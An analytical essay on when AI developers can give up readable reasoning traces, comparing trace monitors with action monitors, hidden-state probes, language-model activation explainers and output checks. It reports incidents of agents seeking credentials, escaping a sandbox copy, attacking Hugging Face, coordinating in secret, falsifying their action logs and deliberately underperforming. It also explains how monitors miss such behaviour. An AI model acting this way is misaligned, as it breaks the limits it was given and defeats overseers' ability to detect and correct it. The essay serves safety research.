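There is even less reason to require a trace from the mail sorter. It sends each message to a department in a single pass, and a mistake makes a customer wait an extra day. Staff can recheck 200 messages a week to see whether the error rate is rising.

The answer would be different if the company used the same model to sort job applications. As in the thyroid diagnoses, a detail such as a person's sex could sway the model without appearing in its traces. If this lowered one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 8%, 1,000 fewer of that group's 50,000 applicants would get one. The model could cause this serious harm with little reasoning, and the company is more likely to find it by comparing interview rates across groups than by reading traces.

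### Outputs that a program can check

An unreadable trace can be acceptable even for important work if someone can check the result without it. The clearest case is a formally verified proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model writes the proof in an exact formal language, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The program applies the same test whether the proof came from a readable trace, latent reasoning or a guess.

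A person still has to check that the proof is about the right thing. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list, and a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof will pass. The company also has to specify that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Even then, the proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as whether the program sends a copy of the list to someone else.

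The check also doesn't cover what the model did while looking for the proof. This hardly matters if the model can only return text to the proof assistant. But a model with internet access could do serious harm, or steal the proof from a mathematician's computer, and still return a valid proof.

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, asked AI agents for the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems did not exist. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, the test used 80 agents based on Gemini 4 Argon, which could visit Epoch AI's website. They searched for administrator credentials, tried to insert commands into the site's database and impersonated Epoch AI's staff.

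When Trajectory Labs moved the test to a local copy of the site, the agents discovered that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one. They also set up a message board where they exchanged ways around the restrictions. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that in three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy address and 487 messages through a hotline that Epoch AI had opened for them. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November.

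The agents had an impossible task and instructions never to give up, so the test doesn't show how often they would behave this way in ordinary work. Epoch AI also hasn't independently verified which models took part. But a program that checked only the agents' answers would have recorded only the failure to solve ten problems, not the attempted break-in. A developer relying on a proof checker therefore has to keep the model away from other systems or monitor its tool use separately. If the model has tools that could do serious damage, the developer should classify the deployment by those tools, regardless of how well the answers can be checked.

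### What DeepMind's framework requires

AI companies already tie many of their safeguards to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy METR studied for the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help someone develop biological weapons or to automate AI research.

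Google DeepMind applies this approach to CoT monitoring, but its conditions have changed. In September 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* had two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which the company described elsewhere as warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively. A model reaches Level 1 when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. For this level, the framework suggested an automated monitor of the model's reasoning trace in high-stakes internal deployments. A model reaches Level 2 when the company cannot rule out the danger even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its scratchpads. DeepMind had no safeguard for Level 2, only continuing research, and it called the whole scheme illustrative.

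The current version, from April 2026, keeps the Level 1 definition almost word for word but calls it the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment. If the company finds the risk from internal deployment unacceptable without additional safeguards, it will apply them (for example, CoT monitoring of high-risk deployments). This is a firmer commitment than the 2025 wording, under which a monitor "may be applied".

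But the new version has no Level 2, so it no longer describes the point at which monitoring stops being enough. An assessment could still lead to the conclusion that monitoring is not enough, because it may cover how good the company's defences are, but the framework sets no minimum for a monitor's recall or any other measure of monitorability. It also allows deployment without enough safeguards if DeepMind judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. That judgement would rest partly on reasoning traces, so it becomes less reliable as the traces become less informative.

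*A Concrete Roadmap* states more explicitly that a developer may rely on CoT monitoring if the model cannot cause a catastrophe without a reasoning trace and if a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the trace makes possible.

The change may already matter. According to the safety report, as quoted by thezvi, Google cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Google monitors Argon's traces and actions, has a team to respond to alarms, and considers CoT monitoring one of its most effective techniques. It also avoids training directly against its monitors. But if Argon can often defeat a trace monitor when it has a motive, Google would have faced the question under the 2025 framework of whether Argon had reached Level 2. Google might have answered no, because concealment makes Argon worse at hard tasks, but the current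 framework doesn't require it to answer.

### One architecture, many deployments

Even a well-designed set of levels is hard to apply, because a developer chooses a model's architecture once, before training, and then offers the model for thousands of different uses. Some settings can vary between deployments. A hospital can ask for traces in English while a games company leaves the language free, and a bank can pay for a longer trace that is easier to monitor. But none of these customers can recover a readable trace from a model that reasons in hidden states. Looped models are a partial exception if the operator can choose the number of loops.

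If a developer uses one model for every deployment, the most dangerous deployment has to determine the architecture. The developer could instead train two models, one with readable reasoning and one with opaque, latent reasoning, but only if the savings pay for the extra training. Suppose latent reasoning would cut a $5 billion annual computing bill by 10%, and low-stakes uses account for 80% of the bill. Moving only those uses to the opaque model would save $400 million a year. If the second model costs $1 billion to train, it would have to stay in service for two and a half years to pay for itself, and developers usually replace their best models sooner. If latent reasoning cut the bill by 40%, the second model would pay for itself in under eight months.

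A developer might also train only the opaque model and sell it only for low-stakes uses, but this limit would be hard to enforce. A customer who bought a route planner could later give it access to the company's bank account. If the developer had published the weights, anyone could use the model for anything. Restricting what the model can access would work better than restricting its stated purpose. For example, a developer that runs the model on its own servers could refuse to connect it to payment systems.

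Because of these difficulties, choosing an architecture is a different kind of decision from choosing the language of a trace. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a written trace for long reasoning, at least until methods for reading a model's internals offer similar insight. It also suggests that a developer might reject an algorithmic change that makes a model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible. Developers should base this comparison on the most dangerous deployment they expect to allow, because an average over all uses would mostly reflect harmless ones, which are much more common.

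Google DeepMind's framework applies too late to settle whether a company should train a model with less readable reasoning. For models at the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, and at the higher levels for AI research, it requires deployment safeguards that make the risk acceptable before external or high-risk internal deployment, but not before further development. A company could follow these rules, train a model with latent reasoning, and only then find that it can't adequately monitor the uses it had planned. It would then have to give up those uses or retrain the model, and either would be expensive enough to make a weaker safeguard look attractive.

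### Use inside the developer's own company

Internal deployments may be the ones that most need a readable trace. DeepMind defines a high-risk internal deployment as one where Google employees use a model for work that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine learning research. An agent doing this work might have access to model weights, training code or the software that monitors it. Subtly sabotaging a research project would also probably take a lot of planning. The harm could therefore be severe and require long reasoning, and the developer, unlike most customers, can read the raw trace.

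The damage could also outlast the agent. If the agent weakened a safety test or altered the training data, the next model might be flawed as a result, and the developer might then use that model to check its successor.

DeepMind has gradually brought internal use of its models under its safety rules. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that the company would extend its safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. The 2026 framework refers to "high-risk" internal deployments instead of large-scale ones. Risk is a better test than scale because one agent that can edit the monitoring software could do more damage than a thousand that summarise meetings.

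The framework still counts the scale of a deployment as a factor in its risk assessment, because small and private deployments may be much less risky than large or public ones. That makes sense for misuse, since fewer users means fewer people who would misuse the model. DeepMind therefore requires no special safeguards against misuse by its own staff beyond measures such as background checks and access restrictions. But if the danger comes from the model itself, keeping the deployment private also leaves fewer outsiders who could notice a problem.

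Timing is another weakness. DeepMind fully assesses a new model's critical capabilities before the first external deployment, but employees might use the model for sensitive research before then. High-risk internal use of a model that has reached one of the levels needs prior approval, but someone first has to establish that it has. DeepMind also manages risk "as appropriate" at various checkpoints throughout development, which may close the gap, though an outsider can't tell from the framework whether it does.

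People still do much of the work that would expose a bad change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but describes some components as becoming automated while humans remain involved. As agents take over more of the work, fewer employees will know the code well enough to spot sabotage, and the company will depend more on its monitors.

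A developer has a strong incentive to use opaque models internally, because faster research agents could help it build the next model before its rivals do. If it adopts an opaque architecture for its products, it could still use an older, readable model to write training code and maintain the monitoring systems. Its research would probably go more slowly, but it would keep readable traces for the work in which sabotage could do the most damage.

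## Whether other oversight tools can replace a readable trace

A developer would have less reason to keep an older, readable model for sensitive work if it could oversee an opaque one by other means. The developer could monitor the opaque model's actions, train classifiers on its hidden states, translate those states into text, or check its finished work. Each method catches some problems that a trace monitor misses, but the best published results don't show that any of them can replace a trace monitor.

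### Monitoring actions and tool calls

An action monitor reads the commands an agent runs, the files it changes, the messages it sends and the responses it gets. It works whether or not the agent writes a trace. It can also catch a harmful command that took no planning, even though the trace might contain nothing suspicious.

Action monitors do well when harm leaves visible signs. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary computing tasks and told some to carry out a second task in secret. Language models then read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and scored how suspicious each step was. The best of these monitors reached an AUROC of 97.7% on one set of such scenarios, SHADE-Arena, and 97.6% on another, BashArena. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would reach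 50%.

These scores are a poor guide to misbehaviour that leaves an agent's actions looking normal, because every agent with a secret task had to act to complete it. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), access to the trace helped monitors when an agent revealed its secret task in its reasoning but not in its tool calls. The paper still uses action-only monitors for its main tests, because a trace may be missing or unfaithful.

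Action monitors can also fail when the service running the model blocks many of the requests. For this reason, the commercial models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried as monitors, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than the best open models.

### Underperformance and test awareness

Deliberate underperformance can look exactly like honest failure. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. A model listed all ten correct answers in its trace but submitted only five answers, two of which it had deliberately made wrong. An action monitor would have registered only the five submitted answers, which a weaker model might have produced in good faith.

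An overseer without the trace could compare the model's results across many tests. If the model usually scores 90% but falls to 30% whenever a high score would lead to restrictions, it is probably hiding its ability. But this comparison takes many runs, and a new model has no earlier results to compare. The problem is serious because developers use capability tests to choose safeguards, and a model that hides its ability could lead them to release it with too few.

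A model's awareness of being tested affects how to interpret everything it does in a test, but that awareness isn't itself an action. In the same study, covert rule-breaking became more common when the researchers removed the model's remarks about being tested from its trace, and less common when they added such remarks. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be partly due to the model recognising that it is being tested.

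Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 tests, and its traces show that it recognised 60 of the 100 as tests. If it misbehaved only in the other 40, its rate of misbehaviour was 5% in the tests it mistook for real work. Someone who monitored only its actions would calculate a rate of 2% and see no reason to correct it.

The trace is an imperfect guide even here. According to The Decoder, words such as "marinade" and "watchers" appeared unusually often in this study's traces, and it was hard to tell what they meant.

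### What a trace adds

How much a developer loses with the trace depends on what its other monitors already catch. Suppose a trace monitor has a recall of 0.8 and an action monitor has a recall of 0.7. If their misses are independent, the trace monitor catches 80% of the attempts that the action monitor misses, so it adds

0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24

and the pair catches 94% of attempts. But if the trace monitor catches everything the action monitor catches, it adds only

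0.8 − 0.7 = 0.10

and the pair catches 80%. Out of 1,000 harmful attempts, removing the trace would let 240 more go unnoticed in the first case and 100 more in the second.

In general, if both monitors catch a share *b* of all attempts,

*added recall* = *recall of the trace monitor* − *b*

With recalls of 0.8 and 0.7, *b* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, so the trace adds between 0.1 and 0.3. To narrow this range, the developer has to run both monitors on the same attempts and count the ones that only the trace monitor catches.

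The value of a trace is therefore its added recall, the share of attempts that only the trace monitor catches. A trace monitor that catches 25% of attempts, all missed by the action monitor, is worth more than one that catches 80% but adds only 10 percentage points to the total caught.

Detections by a trace monitor and by a monitor that doesn't read the trace are unlikely to be independent. Clumsy attempts are easy for both to detect and subtle ones are hard, which increases the overlap in what they catch. Deliberate underperformance reduces the overlap, because the evidence may appear only in the trace. The recall added by the trace monitor will therefore probably vary widely between kinds of misbehaviour.

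The calculation also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose the staff can investigate alarms on 1% of harmless actions, and the action monitor alone already produces that many. To add a trace monitor without exceeding that limit, the developer has to set stricter thresholds for both. If this lowers their recalls to 0.65 and 0.75, and their misses are independent, the pair catches 1 − 0.35 × 0.25, or about 91%. The trace then adds 21 percentage points instead of 24.

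### Classifiers on hidden states

A classifier that reads a model's hidden states is called a probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *c*)</sup>)

where *h* is the hidden state at one layer and one token, and *w* and *c* are numbers learned from labelled examples. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the model is lying. The model has already computed the hidden state, so a probe costs far less to run than a second language model. But only someone with access to the model's internals can use one, which excludes most customers.

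Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes, which combine several layers and many tokens, on up to 152,980 transcripts from a slightly larger collection. The model stated something it had reason to know was false in half of that collection. To monitor an agent, they inserted a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

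The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, slightly above the best action monitors. The difference was much larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, with agents based on the open model Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than an action monitor based on Kimi K3, another open model.

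Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for an agent that works in many steps. If the alarms were independent, about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks would set off at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

Probes can also detect lies that no action monitor could. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For five of the eight, the probes distinguished the model's false denials from its honest denials of goals it didn't have with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7%. A simpler method, which worked about as well, was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of an admission and a denial. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 91.3%, against 90.8% for one of the best types of probe.

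The weakest result was an AUROC of 63%, for a model trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the goal until it has seen itself act on it. When they showed it an example of the underperformance, the AUROC rose to 93%. That supports their explanation, but an overseer who already had such an example would need the probe less.

Another model recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model may not "believe" it has a hidden goal when it talks to a free user. A probe for lies can therefore miss a danger that appears only in some settings if someone runs it in a setting where the danger is absent.

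### Translating hidden states into text

A probe answers a question that someone thought to ask. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) produce open-ended descriptions instead. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, an NLA consists of two language models. The first turns the hidden state at one token into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

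*fraction of variance explained* = 1 − (*mean squared error* ÷ *variance of the hidden states*)

Always guessing the average hidden state would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. To score this high, the second model needs text that carries a good deal of information about the hidden state.

NLAs can show thoughts that a trace leaves out. In one training task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite being told not to, then added a line to its code claiming it had used none. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

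Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test. More than 5% of responses met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. By comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

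On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the written reasoning revealed more awareness than the NLA did. Sampling may partly explain the difference. If the relevant passage makes up 2% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it 36% of the time. But even the tokens next to the model's written remarks produced no sign of awareness, so sampling can't be the whole explanation.

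Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token response would take 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging the hidden states of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With one description for every 64 tokens, the same response would need about 78,000 tokens of description. Averaging made it easier to notice that a model had invented information, because the signs were spread through the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mostly at the start of the model's answer.

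The descriptions are also often wrong. The Decoder reports that about 64% of their general themes were accurate, but only 24% of specific details such as quotations and numbers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) attributes the errors to the training objective, which doesn't penalise false additions that leave the reconstruction unchanged.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor could distinguish the true description of a hidden state from incorrect ones. The monitor chose the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other hidden states, but only 56% to 64% of the time when the alternative was a fluent copy with one to four claims falsified. A description can therefore identify the right moment in a conversation and still mislead an overseer about what the model was thinking.

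Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, whereas *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased along with usefulness. The paper also proposes a training method that slows this increase. Bazzani and Mossing made checkable claims more accurate by rewarding true ones near the end of training. But they could check only a description's claims about the text, and an overseer mainly needs accurate claims about the model's thoughts.

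For now, NLAs are more useful for finding possible explanations than for confirming them. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. Anthropic then found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with foreign-language answers. In a separate test, automated investigators looked for the cause of a model's deliberately trained misbehaviour without seeing its training data. The Decoder reports that they found it in 12% of runs with an NLA and almost never with the other tools.

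Those investigators were looking for something researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. In one example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread a function in a computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. Another model had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from a tool that reads hidden states.

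On this task, none of the three tools tested, including NLAs, improved predictions beyond what a capable reader could make from the text. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the NLA's output in only 0.6% of cases. The two main target models were small and answered without written reasoning, but the tools didn't help with a reasoning model either.

Bazzani and Mossing found another case where a stronger model reading the text could replace the tool. Qwen3-8B guessed facts about a text's author, such as their native language, more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate using only the text than Qwen3-8B was with either source.

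### Checking the finished work

The remaining option is to check the result instead of the reasoning, by running tests, repeating a calculation, looking up a cited record or verifying a proof. This catches unintentional errors, which a probe for lies would miss because it looks for signs of deception. Running the function that Gemma misread would have revealed the error immediately.

Checking a model's output can also catch some deception with very little effort. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and in some cases it invented a record without admitting it. A program that looked up the real record would expose the invention without access to hidden states.

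A correct result can hide a problem in how the model got there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator they had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The answer would have passed a check, but the user would have wrongly assumed that the calculator had returned it. Checking also misses underperformance when nobody knows how good the result could have been. For example, a slow program can pass its tests even if the model could have written one that ran ten times faster.

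If no program can check the work, someone has to judge it, and an automated judge may do this badly even when given the right answer. In the security study by Li and colleagues, the jury did not significantly outperform a rule that always gives the more common verdict, even when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others.

### A fair test of equivalence

The Frontier Model Forum advises preferring written reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight. Following that advice would require a way to tell when that point has come. The natural way is to run the trace monitor and its proposed substitute on the same cases and compare the results separately for each kind of misbehaviour.

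| Misbehaviour | Cases | Caught by trace monitor | Caught by substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage visible in actions | 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both monitors have an overall recall of 80%, but a developer who replaced the trace monitor with the other one would miss 16 of the 20 cases of underperformance instead of 4.

Comparing the two monitors also requires setting both to the same false-alarm rate, low enough for staff to investigate the alarms. Monitors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at that rate. In *Telling FIBS*, the probes and action monitors had similar AUROCs, but the probes had a much higher detection rate on one large model at a 1% false-alarm rate.

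The evidence that a case involves misbehaviour must come from outside the trace. In their hidden-goal experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a trace monitor had flagged and the honest denials that it had not flagged. This made the labels cleaner, but the experiment can't show whether a probe catches lies that a trace monitor misses. Suppose a trace monitor flags 80 of 100 lies and the researchers discard the other 20. A probe that catches 72 of the 80 flagged lies appears to have a recall of 90%, but its recall on all 100 could be anything from 72% to 92%. The trace monitor looks perfect because the researchers used its flags to decide which cases to keep.

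Researchers can get independent evidence by training a known behaviour into a model or by changing the situation and measuring the effect, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made evaluations more realistic and found, as they had expected, that the NLA detected the same amount of test awareness or less. They warn that this validates the direction of a change but not the level. If an NLA detects awareness in 20% of responses, the model doesn't necessarily suspect a test 20% of the time.

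A small test can make two unequal monitors look equivalent. Suppose each catches 80 of 100 cases, including ten that the other misses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recall is then about 9 percentage points in either direction, so the substitute monitor could be considerably worse. Narrowing the interval to 5 points in either direction would take about 310 cases if the monitors kept disagreeing at the same rate, and the developer would need that many for each kind of misbehaviour it cared about.

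Even a large test can't compare a substitute tool with a trace monitor on the same opaque model, because that model has no readable trace. A developer could train the same hidden behaviours into a readable model and an opaque one, then compare how well a trace monitor works on the first with how well the substitute works on the second. But planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because each had helped investigators in earlier tests with planted behaviour, and none helped with behaviour that arose naturally.

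## Reversibility of harms and of design choices

No tool has yet proved a full substitute for a readable trace, so a developer who gives up readability may later regret it. How much that matters depends on whether people can undo any harm the model does in the meantime and whether the developer can return to a readable model.

### Undoing an action

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test in a test branch, a separate copy of a program where changes don't affect users. The version-control system keeps the old file, so a programmer can restore it in a minute. Even if nobody notices for a month, the company loses little as long as nobody merges the branch into the main program.

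Suppose the agent posts 10,000 patients' medical records on a public web page. The company can take the page down within an hour, but it can't delete the copies other people made in that hour. Some leaks, such as those of passwords, are partly reversible because a company can reset the passwords, but it can't change a patient's diagnosis.

An attack on another organisation's computers is even harder to undo, because the developer doesn't control the damaged systems. The victim has to find out what the agent accessed or changed, replace every credential it might have seen, and decide whether to trust its records.

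Slow detection does the most damage when the harm spreads. If an agent leaks 100 records an hour, finding it after ten hours instead of one raises the loss from 100 records to 1,000. If it recruits other agents and the hourly rate keeps doubling, the total after *n* hours is

100 × (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)

which is 100 records after one hour and 102,300 after ten.

A daily review may be enough for actions that people can easily reverse, but harmful actions that are irreversible must be blocked before they happen. A reasoning trace can help, because a plan may appear there first, but only if a monitor reads the trace as the model writes it and can pause the next step. Reading the trace the next morning can only help people work out what happened.

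### What traces revealed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to break into programs through a specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a way to leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI system, and began to work together.

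For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

Much of this was hard to reverse. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, but this didn't change the behaviour behind the messages, so agents in new test runs had started another board by 8 July. Agents first got data out of Hugging Face early on 11 July. By the next morning they had reached private database records and shared them on the board. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off their access on 13 July, but it couldn't undo the disclosure.

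The investigators used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning traces to study why the agents had joined in. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score their work, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. An AI system made these classifications, and METR didn't check them in detail.

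Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. They continued for days because they mistakenly thought OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They also discussed this belief in their messages, so the traces were not the only evidence of it.

The traces show that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." AI classifiers that scanned every transcript found frequent plans to get around automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs of planning to deceive people. They also found three to six agents that considered alerting a human. None did, and a record of actions alone could not have shown that they had considered it.

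The reasoning traces also helped check the record of actions, which was unreliable in places. Some agents learned to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the ones they noticed were small, obvious tests, though they can't rule out subtler ones. Some agents remarked in their reasoning that the trick had worked. A separate scan found no agents planning to falsify their reasoning traces to fool the scorer. A developer who plans to replace trace monitoring with action monitoring should therefore keep the action log where the agent can't alter it.

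Nobody has measured how much of this the investigators would have missed without the traces. The closest comparison comes from their three visits to OpenAI. They had the full contents of the message board by the end of the first visit, but after the second, with about 285 transcripts, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set of transcripts, which let them connect messages to the agents that wrote and read them, reconstruct the large joint projects, and discover the falsified commands. But transcripts contain both actions and reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

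In a post archived by The Code, one investigator writes that the team learned from the agents' reasoning how they thought about helping each other, whether they knew that people did not want this behaviour, and what deception they engaged in. The investigator expects such investigations to get harder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning evolved during an incident and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If training did reinforce it, repairing the damaged systems would not remove the cause, just as wiping the message board did not.

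Even with readable traces, the investigators had an imperfect account. Most transcripts were so long, often millions of tokens, that they relied on agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators were sometimes unsure what parts of a trace meant, and OpenAI let them publish only thirty excerpts verbatim.

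The traces did not stop the attack either. Hashim reports that many people think OpenAI could have intervened much sooner if it had monitored the traces better. The timeline makes this plausible. Early on 9 July, about 45 hours before agents first got data out of Hugging Face, the agent that had started the message board reasoned about asking the others for Hugging Face credentials. It then posted the request, so a monitor that read only actions could also have caught the request. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

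### Going back to a readable design

A developer has to train a new model to abandon an opaque architecture. If the opaque model is still a research prototype, the developer loses only the money spent on the experiment, but switching costs far more once products depend on that architecture.

Suppose latent reasoning halves the computation needed for each request, and the developer uses the saving to serve twice as many customers on the same chips. The developer would then have to double its chips or turn away half its customers to return to readable reasoning.

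Training data can also make it harder to return to readable reasoning. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, as DeepSeek did with its distilled models. A latent model that writes only answers can't supply examples of readable reasoning for its successor. The developer would have to use traces from an older and probably weaker model, or pay people to write new ones. It could reduce this problem by keeping a readable model in service and collecting its traces.

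Hashim reports that some people see any step that might weaken monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon", because they want a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance. A company that takes such a step can later retrain its model, but the norm may be harder to restore because rivals may already have followed.

### Restoring a degraded trace

Some evidence suggests that developers can reverse a loss of monitorability when the model still reasons in text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports deliberately making the traces of three models less informative, then trying to repair them with extra training.

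The training rewards a trace for helping to predict the model's output. For each prompt, the model produces several traces and outputs. The reward for one pair is

*r* = (1/*length of output*) × ln(*p*<sub>own</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>average</sub>)

where *p*<sub>own</sub> is the probability of the output given its own trace, and *p*<sub>average</sub> is its average probability given each of the traces for that prompt. Suppose there are four traces, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, and the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be zero.

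The method caps the reward for the most informative traces, so training concentrates on the others. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from giving old words new private meanings. The training uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to evade one.

In the first experiment, the team trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. Its score for legibility and coverage on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4. The repair training recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. It recovered 42.4% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 23.6% on the AIME. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method recovered "most or all" of the lost monitorability. Looser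 limits on the training recovered more on two of the three benchmarks but gave up more of the token savings, so a developer willing to accept longer traces might recover more.

The other two experiments involved misbehaviour. In one, the team trained a small Qwen model to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor. In the other, the team used invented documents to train a version of GPT-OSS-120B, in the role of a customer-support agent, to deny product defects. The documents also described a monitor that would read the model's reasoning. The last column of the table below is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor missed, so it is approximate.

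| Model | Rate of misbehaviour | Monitor recall | Undetected cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85 |
| Programming, after repair | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17 |
| Customer support, before repair | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34 |
| Customer support, after repair | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2 |

Undetected misbehaviour fell sharply in both models, but in the programming model this was mostly because it cheated less. Even if the monitor's recall had stayed at 1.4%, the repair would have left only about 26 undetected cases per 100. The training had made the model more likely to write traces that already led it to honest solutions. The drop in cheating is welcome, but a developer who only wants to see what a model is doing might not expect the repair to change its behaviour too.

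The customer-support model did not return to its original state. It still denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, compared with 0.7% before the team degraded it. Removing the penalty on changed outputs eliminated the denials, but doing so in the programming experiment raised the monitor's false-alarm rate from 3.9% to 20.1%.

These are controlled tests on models that the researchers had damaged themselves. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the method would work on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, or whether its benefits would last through further training and new pressure to evade monitors.

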